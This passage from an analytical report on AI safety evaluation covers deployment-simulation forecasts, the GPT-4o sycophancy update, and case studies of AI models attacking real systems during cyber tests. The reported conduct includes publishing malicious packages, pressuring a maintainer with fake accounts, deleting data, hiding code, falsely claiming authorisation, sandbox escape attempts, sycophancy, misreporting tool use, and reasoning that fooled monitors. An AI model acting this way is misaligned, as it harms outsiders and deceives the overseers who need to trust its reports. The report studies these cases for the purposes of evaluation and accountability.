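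The reviewer can therefore treat a high rate as a reason to delay release or add safeguards, and a large difference between similar models as a reason to look closer. She should be much more reluctant to treat a low rate as a reason to approve a model, especially if the model often identifies the scenarios as possible tests or its training included similar cases.

### Research that would make the rates more useful

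More realistic scenarios would help most where the environment reveals that the scenario is a test. The institute's method of rebuilding real work sessions is a good start, and testers could extend it by looking for small temptations in ordinary work, such as a chance to skip a tedious check. Models would be less likely to identify these as tests than a request to rewrite another model's values. But small temptations can't replace tests of the gravest misconduct, because a model that never skips a check might still misbehave when the stakes are high.

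To find out whether an improvement extends beyond the test, developers need held-out audits, which use scenarios that played no part in training. An outside body could keep the scenarios secret and replace them when a developer has trained on something similar. The audit should cover different kinds of situations, because in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, testing only new versions of the same dilemma would probably have made the narrow training look successful.

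Developers should publish how often a model suspects it is being tested and how that suspicion changes its behaviour. They could run each scenario with and without a cue that it is a test, and report how often the behaviour being studied occurs in each case. Detecting a rise from 3% to 6% with 95% probability would take about 1,200 independent runs under each condition, which would cost far less than recruiting that many people for a laboratory trial. Convincing a model that it isn't in a test is much harder than telling it that it is. Researchers can try to suppress the suspicion by altering the model's internal activity, but they must then show that the alteration didn't change its behaviour in some other way.

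For medical advice, the most useful addition would be a set of patient profiles and answers that doctors have graded independently. Researchers could then check whether automated graders flag answers that are dangerous for particular patients, including when the most important fact about the patient appeared nine messages earlier.

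## Forecasts checked against real use

How often a model fails in use depends on what real users ask, and a developer with a model already on the market has a record of those requests. OpenAI uses this record in deployment simulation, running an unreleased model on real past conversations to estimate how often it will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and compares its forecasts with what the models did after release.

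### How the simulation works

Suppose OpenAI wants to forecast how GPT-5.4 will behave in ChatGPT while the public is still using GPT-5.2. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. They delete everything after each chosen message, including GPT-5.2's reply, and have GPT-5.4 write a new reply.

An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the researchers' list. The researchers add anything it finds, write a grading instruction for each kind and freeze the instructions. A language model grades the replies, and the share it flags is the forecast. After the release, the researchers apply the same grader and instructions to real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compare the share flagged with the forecast.

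This would help the reviewer with her hardest problem. The sample would include conversations in which a patient mentioned warfarin nine messages before he brought up his sore knee, with those messages intact and about as often as such conversations occur in real use. She would have to write the grading instruction herself, because dangerous medical advice is not among the 20 behaviours OpenAI tracked.

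Real conversations also look less like tests to a model. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled 5.4% of the real transcripts and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests. The figure was at least 98.9% for every group of traditional tests.

### The forecasts and the outcomes

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The 20 behaviours included disallowed content, such as hate, and misaligned conduct, such as lying about the result of a web search. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their predictions and scoring rules, along with three hypotheses:

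- The simulation would beat the assumption that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with GPT-5.2.
- It would beat forecasts based on "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.
- No new kind of misalignment would appear in more than about 0.003% of replies.

The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, before the release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before any member looked at the outcomes. The main results come from these April forecasts. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either rival.

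The simulation did best at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Thirteen disallowed behaviours changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts for seven (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where they drew no bad answers from any model and so predicted no change. Without that category, the simulation's lead is smaller, with nine of ten correct against seven for the prompts. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

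Forecasts of the rate itself were generally within a factor of two to five. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4 as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
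| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted this would become much rarer, but the rate more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

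The simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates about as well as assuming no change from GPT-5.2. Its median error was 1.48, compared with 1.53 for GPT-5.2's old rates. The simulation was closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, so the first hypothesis failed. It was much more useful when rates changed, and was closer on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5. A reviewer most needs to know about these behaviours, but she can't tell in advance which they will be.

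The simulation also tended to underestimate risk. Nine of its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by more than a factor of 1.5, and all nine were too low. A reviewer using these forecasts would have reason to add a safety margin, but a margin wide enough to cover calculator hacking would make most of the other forecasts useless.

On the second hypothesis, the simulation's forecasts were more accurate than those from the challenging prompts for six of nine behaviours, and the overall difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation because they had corrected a mistake in the challenging-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

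The third hypothesis held up, as the audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. That conclusion assumes the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times in the sample of about 700,000 conversations. The evidence for this assumption is weak, because calculator hacking was the only new misalignment the researchers know of across these releases. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and they showed afterwards that an audit of simulated conversations would have caught it. But one success with a fairly common behavior is little evidence that the audit would notice a rarer one.

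### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulated setting differs from the real one, or because people talk differently to the new model than they did to the old one. Williams and colleagues measured the first error by rerunning GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release and comparing the results with its original behavior. The model and the conversations were the same, so any systematic difference had to come from the setting. They measured the second error by comparing GPT-5.4's simulated replies to its own users with its simulated replies to GPT-5.2's users.

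Differences between the test setting and the live product caused most of the largest errors. If the setting had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the errors arose mainly because they generated replies with different software from the live product's, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging, since software is easier to correct than a change in what people ask. But errors from the setting sometimes partly cancelled errors from changes in what people asked, so fixing one could make some forecasts worse.

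Rates also changed while a model was in use. For the typical behaviour, they varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next. Updates to the standing instructions OpenAI gives the model probably caused some of this variation. A rate measured in March may therefore be a poor guide to April, even for the same model, and the researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

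Agents are harder to simulate because they may make hundreds of calls to tools that read or change files. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage the forecast is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. At first, a model asked to pick the real session out of a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In this setting, they forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

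### Conversations missing from the sample

The main study covered only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, the coding product and all products that outside companies build on OpenAI's models. A conversation in which a user uploaded a photograph of a prescription instead of typing "warfarin" would not have been in the sample. People may also choose temporary chats for sensitive subjects, so the sample may underrepresent some of the most important conversations.

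Outsiders can't see OpenAI's records, but they can run a weaker version of the method with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users let researchers publish these transcripts in return for free access. Williams and colleagues had three models write new final replies to 100,000 of the conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing.

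That is good enough for a rough check on a developer's figures, and an outside body could run the same conversations through models from several companies. But WildChat was collected when people used chatbots for fewer things, and it is of little use for studying agents. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which some of the graders rely on. Without that reasoning, the average error for misaligned conduct rose from 2.5 to 3.1, although this difference could be due to chance. An outside group can also forecast before a release only if the developer gives it the model early.

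### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows that a developer can test a model on real users and still misjudge it. The update made the model sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company knew before the release.

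The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for replies like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The new version generally did well on the standard tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the testers' unease and released the new version.

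OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

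Unlike most safety tests, the A/B test involved real people using the model for their own purposes. It failed because it measured whether they liked the replies, and people tend to like being agreed with. A representative sample doesn't help if the developer measures the wrong thing. Deployment simulation has the same weakness for any behaviour without a grader, though its open-ended audit might have detected the flattery. The audit could also have missed it, because the audit examines one reply at a time and some of the harm may come from weeks of agreement.

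Standard benchmarks can miss this kind of change in other models too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who trained models to sound warmer. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, but their benchmark scores barely changed.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to block a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to its testers' impressions. That seems wise, but this is only one case in which the testers were right. Nobody has published how often testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine, so it is hard to say how much their unease should count.

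### Three hundred thousand medical calls

The same international report cites a medical study as evidence that good benchmark scores don't guarantee safe behaviour. According to the report, models with strong scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses "across more than 300,000 real interactions". The study, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, is a 2025 paper by Bhimani and colleagues at Hippocratic AI. The company's product, Polaris, talks to patients by telephone to educate them and follow up on their care, but it does not diagnose.

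The word "real" is misleading here because the 307,000 calls were tests by 6,234 American nurses and physicians. The company counts its calls with patients separately. The study is therefore a very large test before release rather than a check on a forecast. Nurses on the company's staff reviewed every flagged call, and physicians settled the difficult ones. The share of correct advice rose from about 80% in the earliest version to 99.38% in Polaris 3.0.

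Overall accuracy improved steadily, but the rate of advice that raised concerns about severe harm rose from 0.06% to 0.10% before falling to 0.00%. A system can therefore give more correct answers overall and still make more of the worst mistakes. A rate that rounds to 0.00% could be almost as high as 1 in 20,000. At that rate, nearly 500 of the roughly 10 million real patient calls the company now reports would include such advice.

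Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, report a clinical safety score of 99.9% on those real calls. The score is for a newer version than the one tested earlier, and the company never registered a forecast to compare it with, so it doesn't clearly confirm the earlier tests. The company also ran both studies of its own product.

Their more useful finding is that the error rate depends heavily on the rest of the product. The main model alone made medication errors at a rate of 3.1%, but the rate fell to 0.01% when more than thirty supervising models checked it. One of these supervisors looks for over-the-counter drugs that a patient's condition rules out, and a check like this might have stopped the chatbot from recommending ibuprofen. A forecast based on the main model alone would have overstated the error rate by a factor of about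 300, so developers need to simulate the whole product, including all its safeguards.

### From bad answers to injuries

Even a perfect forecast of this kind would count only bad answers. Suppose the reviewer correctly predicts two dangerous replies per 100,000 health conversations, or 20,000 in a billion. If a third of those patients take a drug they would not otherwise have taken, and one in a hundred of them has a serious bleed as a result, about 67 people are injured. If only a tenth take the drug and one in a thousand bleeds, two are injured. These numbers are invented, but the two injury totals differ by a factor of 33, far more than the simulation's typical error. To narrow that range, researchers would have to follow patients after the conversation ends.

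The method also assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. This was roughly true from one GPT-5 release to the next. The assumption may fail when a model can do something new, such as managing a patient's prescriptions, because no past conversation contains that request. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show the method would still work after such a change.

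Replaying past conversations is also a poor way to predict deliberate misuse. People who set out to misuse a model generate a tiny share of ordinary traffic, and they have good reason to avoid the kinds of account that OpenAI sampled. They change tactics when a new model blocks the old ones, so replaying an attack that worked on GPT-5.2 shows whether that attack still works, but not what they would try instead.

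Sample size also limits how rare a behaviour the forecasts can detect. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Developers still need experts to attack the model deliberately when testing for the catastrophes that California's law covers.

### Publishing the scores

If developers published forecasts like these for every release and scored them afterwards, regulators would learn how much to trust the next forecast. Developers can currently call a model's risk low without saying what would prove that claim wrong. California already requires them to publish risk summaries. Adding predicted rates and a date for checking them would take little extra work, at least for a company that already runs the simulation.

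The simplest safeguard is to lodge the forecast with an outside body before release. In OpenAI's own study, the registered figure for how often GPT-5.2 fabricated facts was 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, an error that made the simulation look better than it was. The researchers found and disclosed the mistake, and because the original figure was registered, anyone can see how the correction changed the result. Developers should also have to report how accurate a forecast of no change would have been, since a forecast that can't beat last month's figures adds little.

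The choice of scoring rule matters more than it may seem. OpenAI's rule was

score = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate, N the number of real replies and K the number that the grader flagged. Lower scores are better. The rule rewards honest forecasts, but it gives common behaviours more weight. The forecast for fabricated facts was 2.5 times too low and cost the simulation more, relative to assuming no change, than the forecast for calculator hacking, which was 21 times too low. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have come out ahead on average. A regulator would probably want to weight behaviours by how much harm they do, so that a miss on sexual content involving minors counts for more than a miss on invented trivia.

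A forecast can score well and still miss a danger, because the same grader judges both the simulated and the real replies. If the grader overlooks a danger such as ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin, it will do so in both sets, and the forecast will look accurate. Also, when a forecast predicts enough harm to stop a release, nobody finds out whether it was right. A published record would therefore consist mostly of reassuring forecasts, and a regulator would learn much less from it about how often alarming forecasts are false alarms.

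Developers could also use the scores to decide what to test next. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) describes a precedent from medicine. An American incident database revealed that some devices failed more often for patients of certain races, and health officials then issued guidance on including those groups in trials before approval. This kind of feedback hardly exists for chatbots that advise patients. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, which searched the literature up to August 2026, notes that reviews of the field consistently call the lack of assessment after release a critical gap.

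## Case reports: reconstructing what a model did and why

A doctor who can't run a trial can still write a case report, a detailed account of what happened to one patient. In 2026, developers and testers wrote similar accounts of AI models that attacked real companies and people during cybersecurity tests. They had a full transcript of each model's actions and a copy of the model they could rerun, but a court hearing the ulcer case might have neither.

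Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which AI models attacked real systems during capture-the-flag exercises, where the task is to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. The same outside company built all the exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and then got into a security company's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. An unreleased research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 each broke into a third party's system.

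The fifth case came from the UK AI Security Institute's own tests in July, in which it had deliberately enabled internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

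### Reading the reasoning, and a first explanation that failed

Anthropic's main method was to read the reasoning a model writes before each action. Mythos 5's reasoning repeatedly called the internet a simulation. On July 30, Anthropic said that the incidents it knew of at the time were closer to operational failures, because Claude appeared to believe its targets were part of the exercise.

By September 9, Anthropic had changed its mind, and it now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards a conclusion that let it carry on. Its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. So the model could recognise the signs, but during the incident it had clearly read the evidence that way in only 1% of its actions.

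Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was Claude's own account. The main limit of this method is that models don't always write down everything that affects their choices. The written reasoning is the quickest evidence to read, so an investigator in a hurry could easily make the same mistake.

### Questions in the middle of a transcript

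Researchers can also cut a transcript off at a chosen point, insert a question from a person and see how the model answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged a possible real-world impact in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, that figure was close to zero, even though the model had seen more evidence in between that the internet was real.

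The wording of the question affects the answer. "What's going on?" often produces a different reply from a direct question about the internet. When researchers described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, the share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When Mythos 5 admitted a small chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or cut back its plans only 7% of the time.

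Opus 4.7's answers were just as changeable. In 75% of samples it said it had authorisation to enter the real company's system, but when asked who had granted it, it conceded every time that it had none. Answers this inconsistent are unreliable. The questioning was also not part of the original run, so the answers are at best indirect evidence of what drove the model during it.

### Looking inside the model

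Anthropic used two tools to examine the models' internal activity. One turns the activity into a short description in English, and the other measures how closely it resembles the activity that usually comes before a given word. At 234 of its actions, Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated. At 44 of these, the first tool's description indicated that the environment was real, although the model's text expressed no doubt that it was simulated.

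Anthropic treats this as weak evidence. The first tool can produce false descriptions, and the second produces only single-word scores. While the model was writing an argument for continuing, some descriptions included the phrase "building a justification for continuing". That sounds damning, but the tool may only have described the text. The 44 cases are also hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool gives false alarms.

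### Rerunning the decision

Transcript resampling means rerunning a model from a point in a recorded session, often with one thing changed, to see whether it acts the same way. This comes close to a but-for test. Researchers can return Mythos 5 to the same decision as often as they like, whereas they can't rerun the evening when the man with the ulcer asked about his knee.

The investigators returned the model to the point where it was about to decide to publish the package, and added clues that its target was real. The share of reruns in which the model reasoned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its actions did not change significantly. In one rerun it noted that it might be looking at the real package index or a very complete simulation, and wrote that it was "proceeding regardless". The lack of a significant change is the strongest evidence against the July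 explanation. If the model had attacked only because it thought its target was fake, it should have attacked less often once it had doubts.

The researchers then added a line explicitly stating that the target was a live machine on the public internet. The model did not publish the package by the original route in any rerun, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

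Anthropic also tried reminding the model that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing it had read, it stopped at once in 90% of reruns. That rate fell to 55% when the model had taken one turn since the reminder, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents.

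The bounds on the probability of causation also apply to the chance that a change would have prevented the original action. The model's rate of acting in unchanged reruns replaces the rate of harm with the model, and its rate after the change replaces the rate of harm without it. Confounding is not a problem, because the researchers decide which reruns get the change. Without the reminder, the model carried on in every rerun, so the upper and lower bounds are equal. The chance that the reminder would have prevented the action is 90% if it comes last and 40% if it comes three turns earlier. For the plain statement that the machine was live, the chance of preventing the original route is 100%. For the subtler clues, the two rates are about the same, so the lower bound is about zero. The formula leaves the upper bound high because the clues could have stopped some attacks and started others,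 but a sign that the target is real seems unlikely to encourage a model to attack it.

The accuracy of these figures depends on how closely the reruns match the original environment, which edited passages and simulated responses can't perfectly reproduce. The reruns also start partway through, so the model may be continuing misconduct that is already in its context. Anthropic used language models to grade the results, and it trusts comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates.

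The timing of the reminder matters too. A tester would normally set the scope in the opening instructions, dozens of actions before this decision. An instruction placed there might work worse than the late reminder because it is so far from the decision, or better because the model would read it before committing to a plan. Testing this would require rerunning whole sessions, and the originals took 10 to 34 hours each.

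The man's lawyer could run this kind of test with the log of his conversation and the same version of the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot recommended ibuprofen in 80% of reruns, but in only 8% when the lawyer added an instruction to check for drug interactions. There would then be at least a 90% chance that the instruction would have changed the answer the man got. The reruns could not show whether he would have taken the ibuprofen in his bathroom cabinet without the recommendation.

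### Similar attacks with different causes

The same evidence can have little effect on two models for different reasons. Opus 4.7 had already said openly that its target was a real company, and when Anthropic inserted a record showing that the business was years old, the share of reruns in which the model acted against it only fell from 69% to 67%. Telling the model that it lacked permission had a much larger effect. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share to 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read pages or data. A note from the operator prohibiting access cut the share to zero.

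The research model's assigned target shut down automatically partway through the exercise, and the model looked for a replacement. When researchers changed the instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of discovering the shutdown. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon a broken task eight times, but the command didn't work. A working command for ending the task might have prevented that attack too, although Anthropic has not rerun the incident to check.

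A single outcome can also mislead. The research model's original transcript made it look more cautious than it was, because the model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped, apparently correcting its own mistake. When researchers reran it from that point for up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns. If it had the same 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have stopped within 200 actions about two times in three. If a model that carries on once tends to keep going, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

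### The incident that the first search missed

Anthropic found its first three incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering records for METR, its staff found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts the search had missed.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

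Finding four known cases again is a modest test of a search. A search that misses a quarter of all incidents would still find all four about a third of the time, and at 95% confidence, a perfect score is compatible with missing about half. The test is even weaker if anyone adjusted the search to fit the known cases.

Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, which uses Claude Opus 4.8 to read transcripts after the event, would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A reviewer from the same family of models could make the same mistake during a search. Anthropic could measure this by planting disguised copies of known incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

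iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the British institute had also scanned about 40,000 of its own old transcripts for similar behaviour.

### No single cause in training

Anthropic searched its training runs for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Milder versions appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes for recent models. They did not become more common during training, which suggests that training wasn't directly rewarding them.

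A closer match to the incident appeared in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes. The model excused reckless or dishonest acts, such as paying with a colleague's card, on the grounds that the setting was simulated, which it was. Anthropic suspects its models may assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations.

The best lead came from comparing versions of Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained one version with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and another without them. It released the second, partly because employees found it much more usable and there were weak signs that the exercises made the model lazy. After the release, Anthropic took a copy from midway through training and trained it on a wider set of these exercises. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10 (worst), this copy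 averaged about 5.2 before the extra training and 2.8 after it, while the released model averaged 4.1. Anthropic now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake.

This is a fairly good but-for test applied to training, because both models started from the same copy. But the scores came from 12 simulated scenarios, so they don't show that the exercises would have prevented the attack on PyPI. Tracing the behaviour to particular training examples is a separate, harder problem.

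### The British investigation

UK AISI's investigation of Mythos 5, published on October 23, used a different form of resampling. During a long task, a model periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from there. Mythos 5's summary had described real people as "personas", which carried the mistake into the next stretch of work. The researchers replaced this wording with neutral terms. They then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation.

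With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every one of 25 reruns. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in three of 25. Yet when asked directly, it usually needed only about four clarifications to say that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Most of the other models tested also attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause harm.

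This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain sentence always stopped the original action, but the two studied different incidents and placed their edits differently. Anthropic put its sentence in the latest output the model had read, while the institute put its clarifications in a summary. The scope reminder quickly lost its effect, so placement may explain much of the difference in results. In a lawsuit, each side's expert could place the edit where it favoured their case, and the two could reach opposite conclusions.

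The institute also catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files. Every bad argument favoured this conclusion, which allowed the attack. The institute calls this "motivated reasoning", which is close to what Anthropic means by biased reasoning.

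Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". In September, Anthropic had said that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in the four earlier incidents, but this was not true of the UK AISI incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), when a reviewer found problems in the code, the model called them an honest mistake, pretended to fix them and tried to put the malicious part back.

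### Two tests of the newer models

Both organisations also simulated the incidents to see how other models would behave. Anthropic counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, and the institute counted the runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Anthropic: severely harmful action | UK AISI: attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
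| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 is by far the worst in both columns, which its release documents had not predicted. Before release, Anthropic had described its behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. The columns differ greatly for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's test counted more kinds of misconduct, including faking an identity, and its automated tester actively tried to provoke them. Reading only one column would lead someone to badly misjudge how much evidence there is that the problem has gone away.

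Other models did this too. In the institute's test, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, up from 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. But Astra said in 89% of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated, so its rate is hard to interpret.

According to XenoSpectrum's summary of the October reports, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped the newer Claude models do better, while the institute can't rule out that they were cautious because they recognised a test. The newer models raised the possibility that they were in an alignment evaluation much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of the institute's runs.

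Anthropic's comparison of training versions supports its explanation, but the extra exercises could also have made the model better at spotting tests. Anthropic's replays of the original transcripts help address this concern because those sessions had touched the real internet. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. But on the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back. Anthropic cautions that such replays cover a single turn and have one model continue another's work.

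Suspicion can also make a model behave worse, because it may attack more readily if it thinks its targets are fake. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models did serious harm only when they said the environment was fake. Better training and greater suspicion probably both contributed to the improvement, but neither investigation can separate their effects.

### Dividing the blame

A but-for test can identify several causes of the same event. Anthropic's experiments and reconstructions point to at least five things that could have prevented one or more of its incidents.

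| What could have been different | Evidence that it would have mattered |
|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened |
| Safeguards | The filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents tested |
| Instructions | A note prohibiting access stopped Opus 4.7 in every rerun |
| A way to give up | The research model used one every time after its target shut down |
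| A different model | Opus 5 held back in every rerun at Mythos 5's decision point |

These results can't be converted into shares of blame, because each change might have been enough by itself. Blame depends on what each party should have done, and some alternatives were less realistic than others. Switching on the filters, for instance, would have ended the legitimate test along with the attack, because the filters exist to block hacking and the exercise's own instructions would have triggered them.

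Monitoring is a more reasonable expectation. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, distinguishes the cases by how the models reached the internet. OpenAI's agents escaped containment in a separate incident, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs by accident, and the British institute connected its models on purpose. Martin says the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the models.

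The institute accepts part of the responsibility. Bot Mutiny quotes its statement that its design choices "enabled the behaviour" to some degree. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute hadn't told the models to avoid the internet. Some of the instructions also mistakenly prohibited using the network needed for the solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to use it anyway in seven of ten such runs. The institute had set a task that couldn't be completed within the rules, but the model had also ignored a written prohibition. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, and UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says it has since tightened internet controls and added live monitoring.

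The open connection explains how the attacks reached real people, but not why a model deceived or attacked them. This distinction will matter more in ordinary use, because a company that deliberately gives an agent internet access can't blame the harm on an accidental connection. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack. However, in its own simulations of software and data work, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its sandbox in 59% of runs, although Mythos 5.1 never did.

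### Developers investigating themselves

Anthropic made the model, ran the tests, held the records and chose which experiments to run and publish. It first put most of the blame on the setup, which was convenient for a company selling the model. To its credit, it withdrew that explanation, released the Mythos 5 transcript and admitted a mistake in training that no outsider could have found. The investigation deserves some extra trust because it embarrassed Anthropic, but if a less candid company investigated itself, outsiders couldn't tell what it had left out.

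The institute designed the test, so it looks better if the fault lies with the model. It also lacked information about how Anthropic had trained Mythos 5, so its suggestion that training may favour reasoning that gets tasks finished remains a hypothesis. The two organisations let a few of each other's researchers read the full transcripts, which makes their agreement about Mythos 5 more convincing than either report alone.

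METR could provide a more independent account. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks, and UK AISI is sharing its transcripts too. METR's review was not yet available when the October reports came out.

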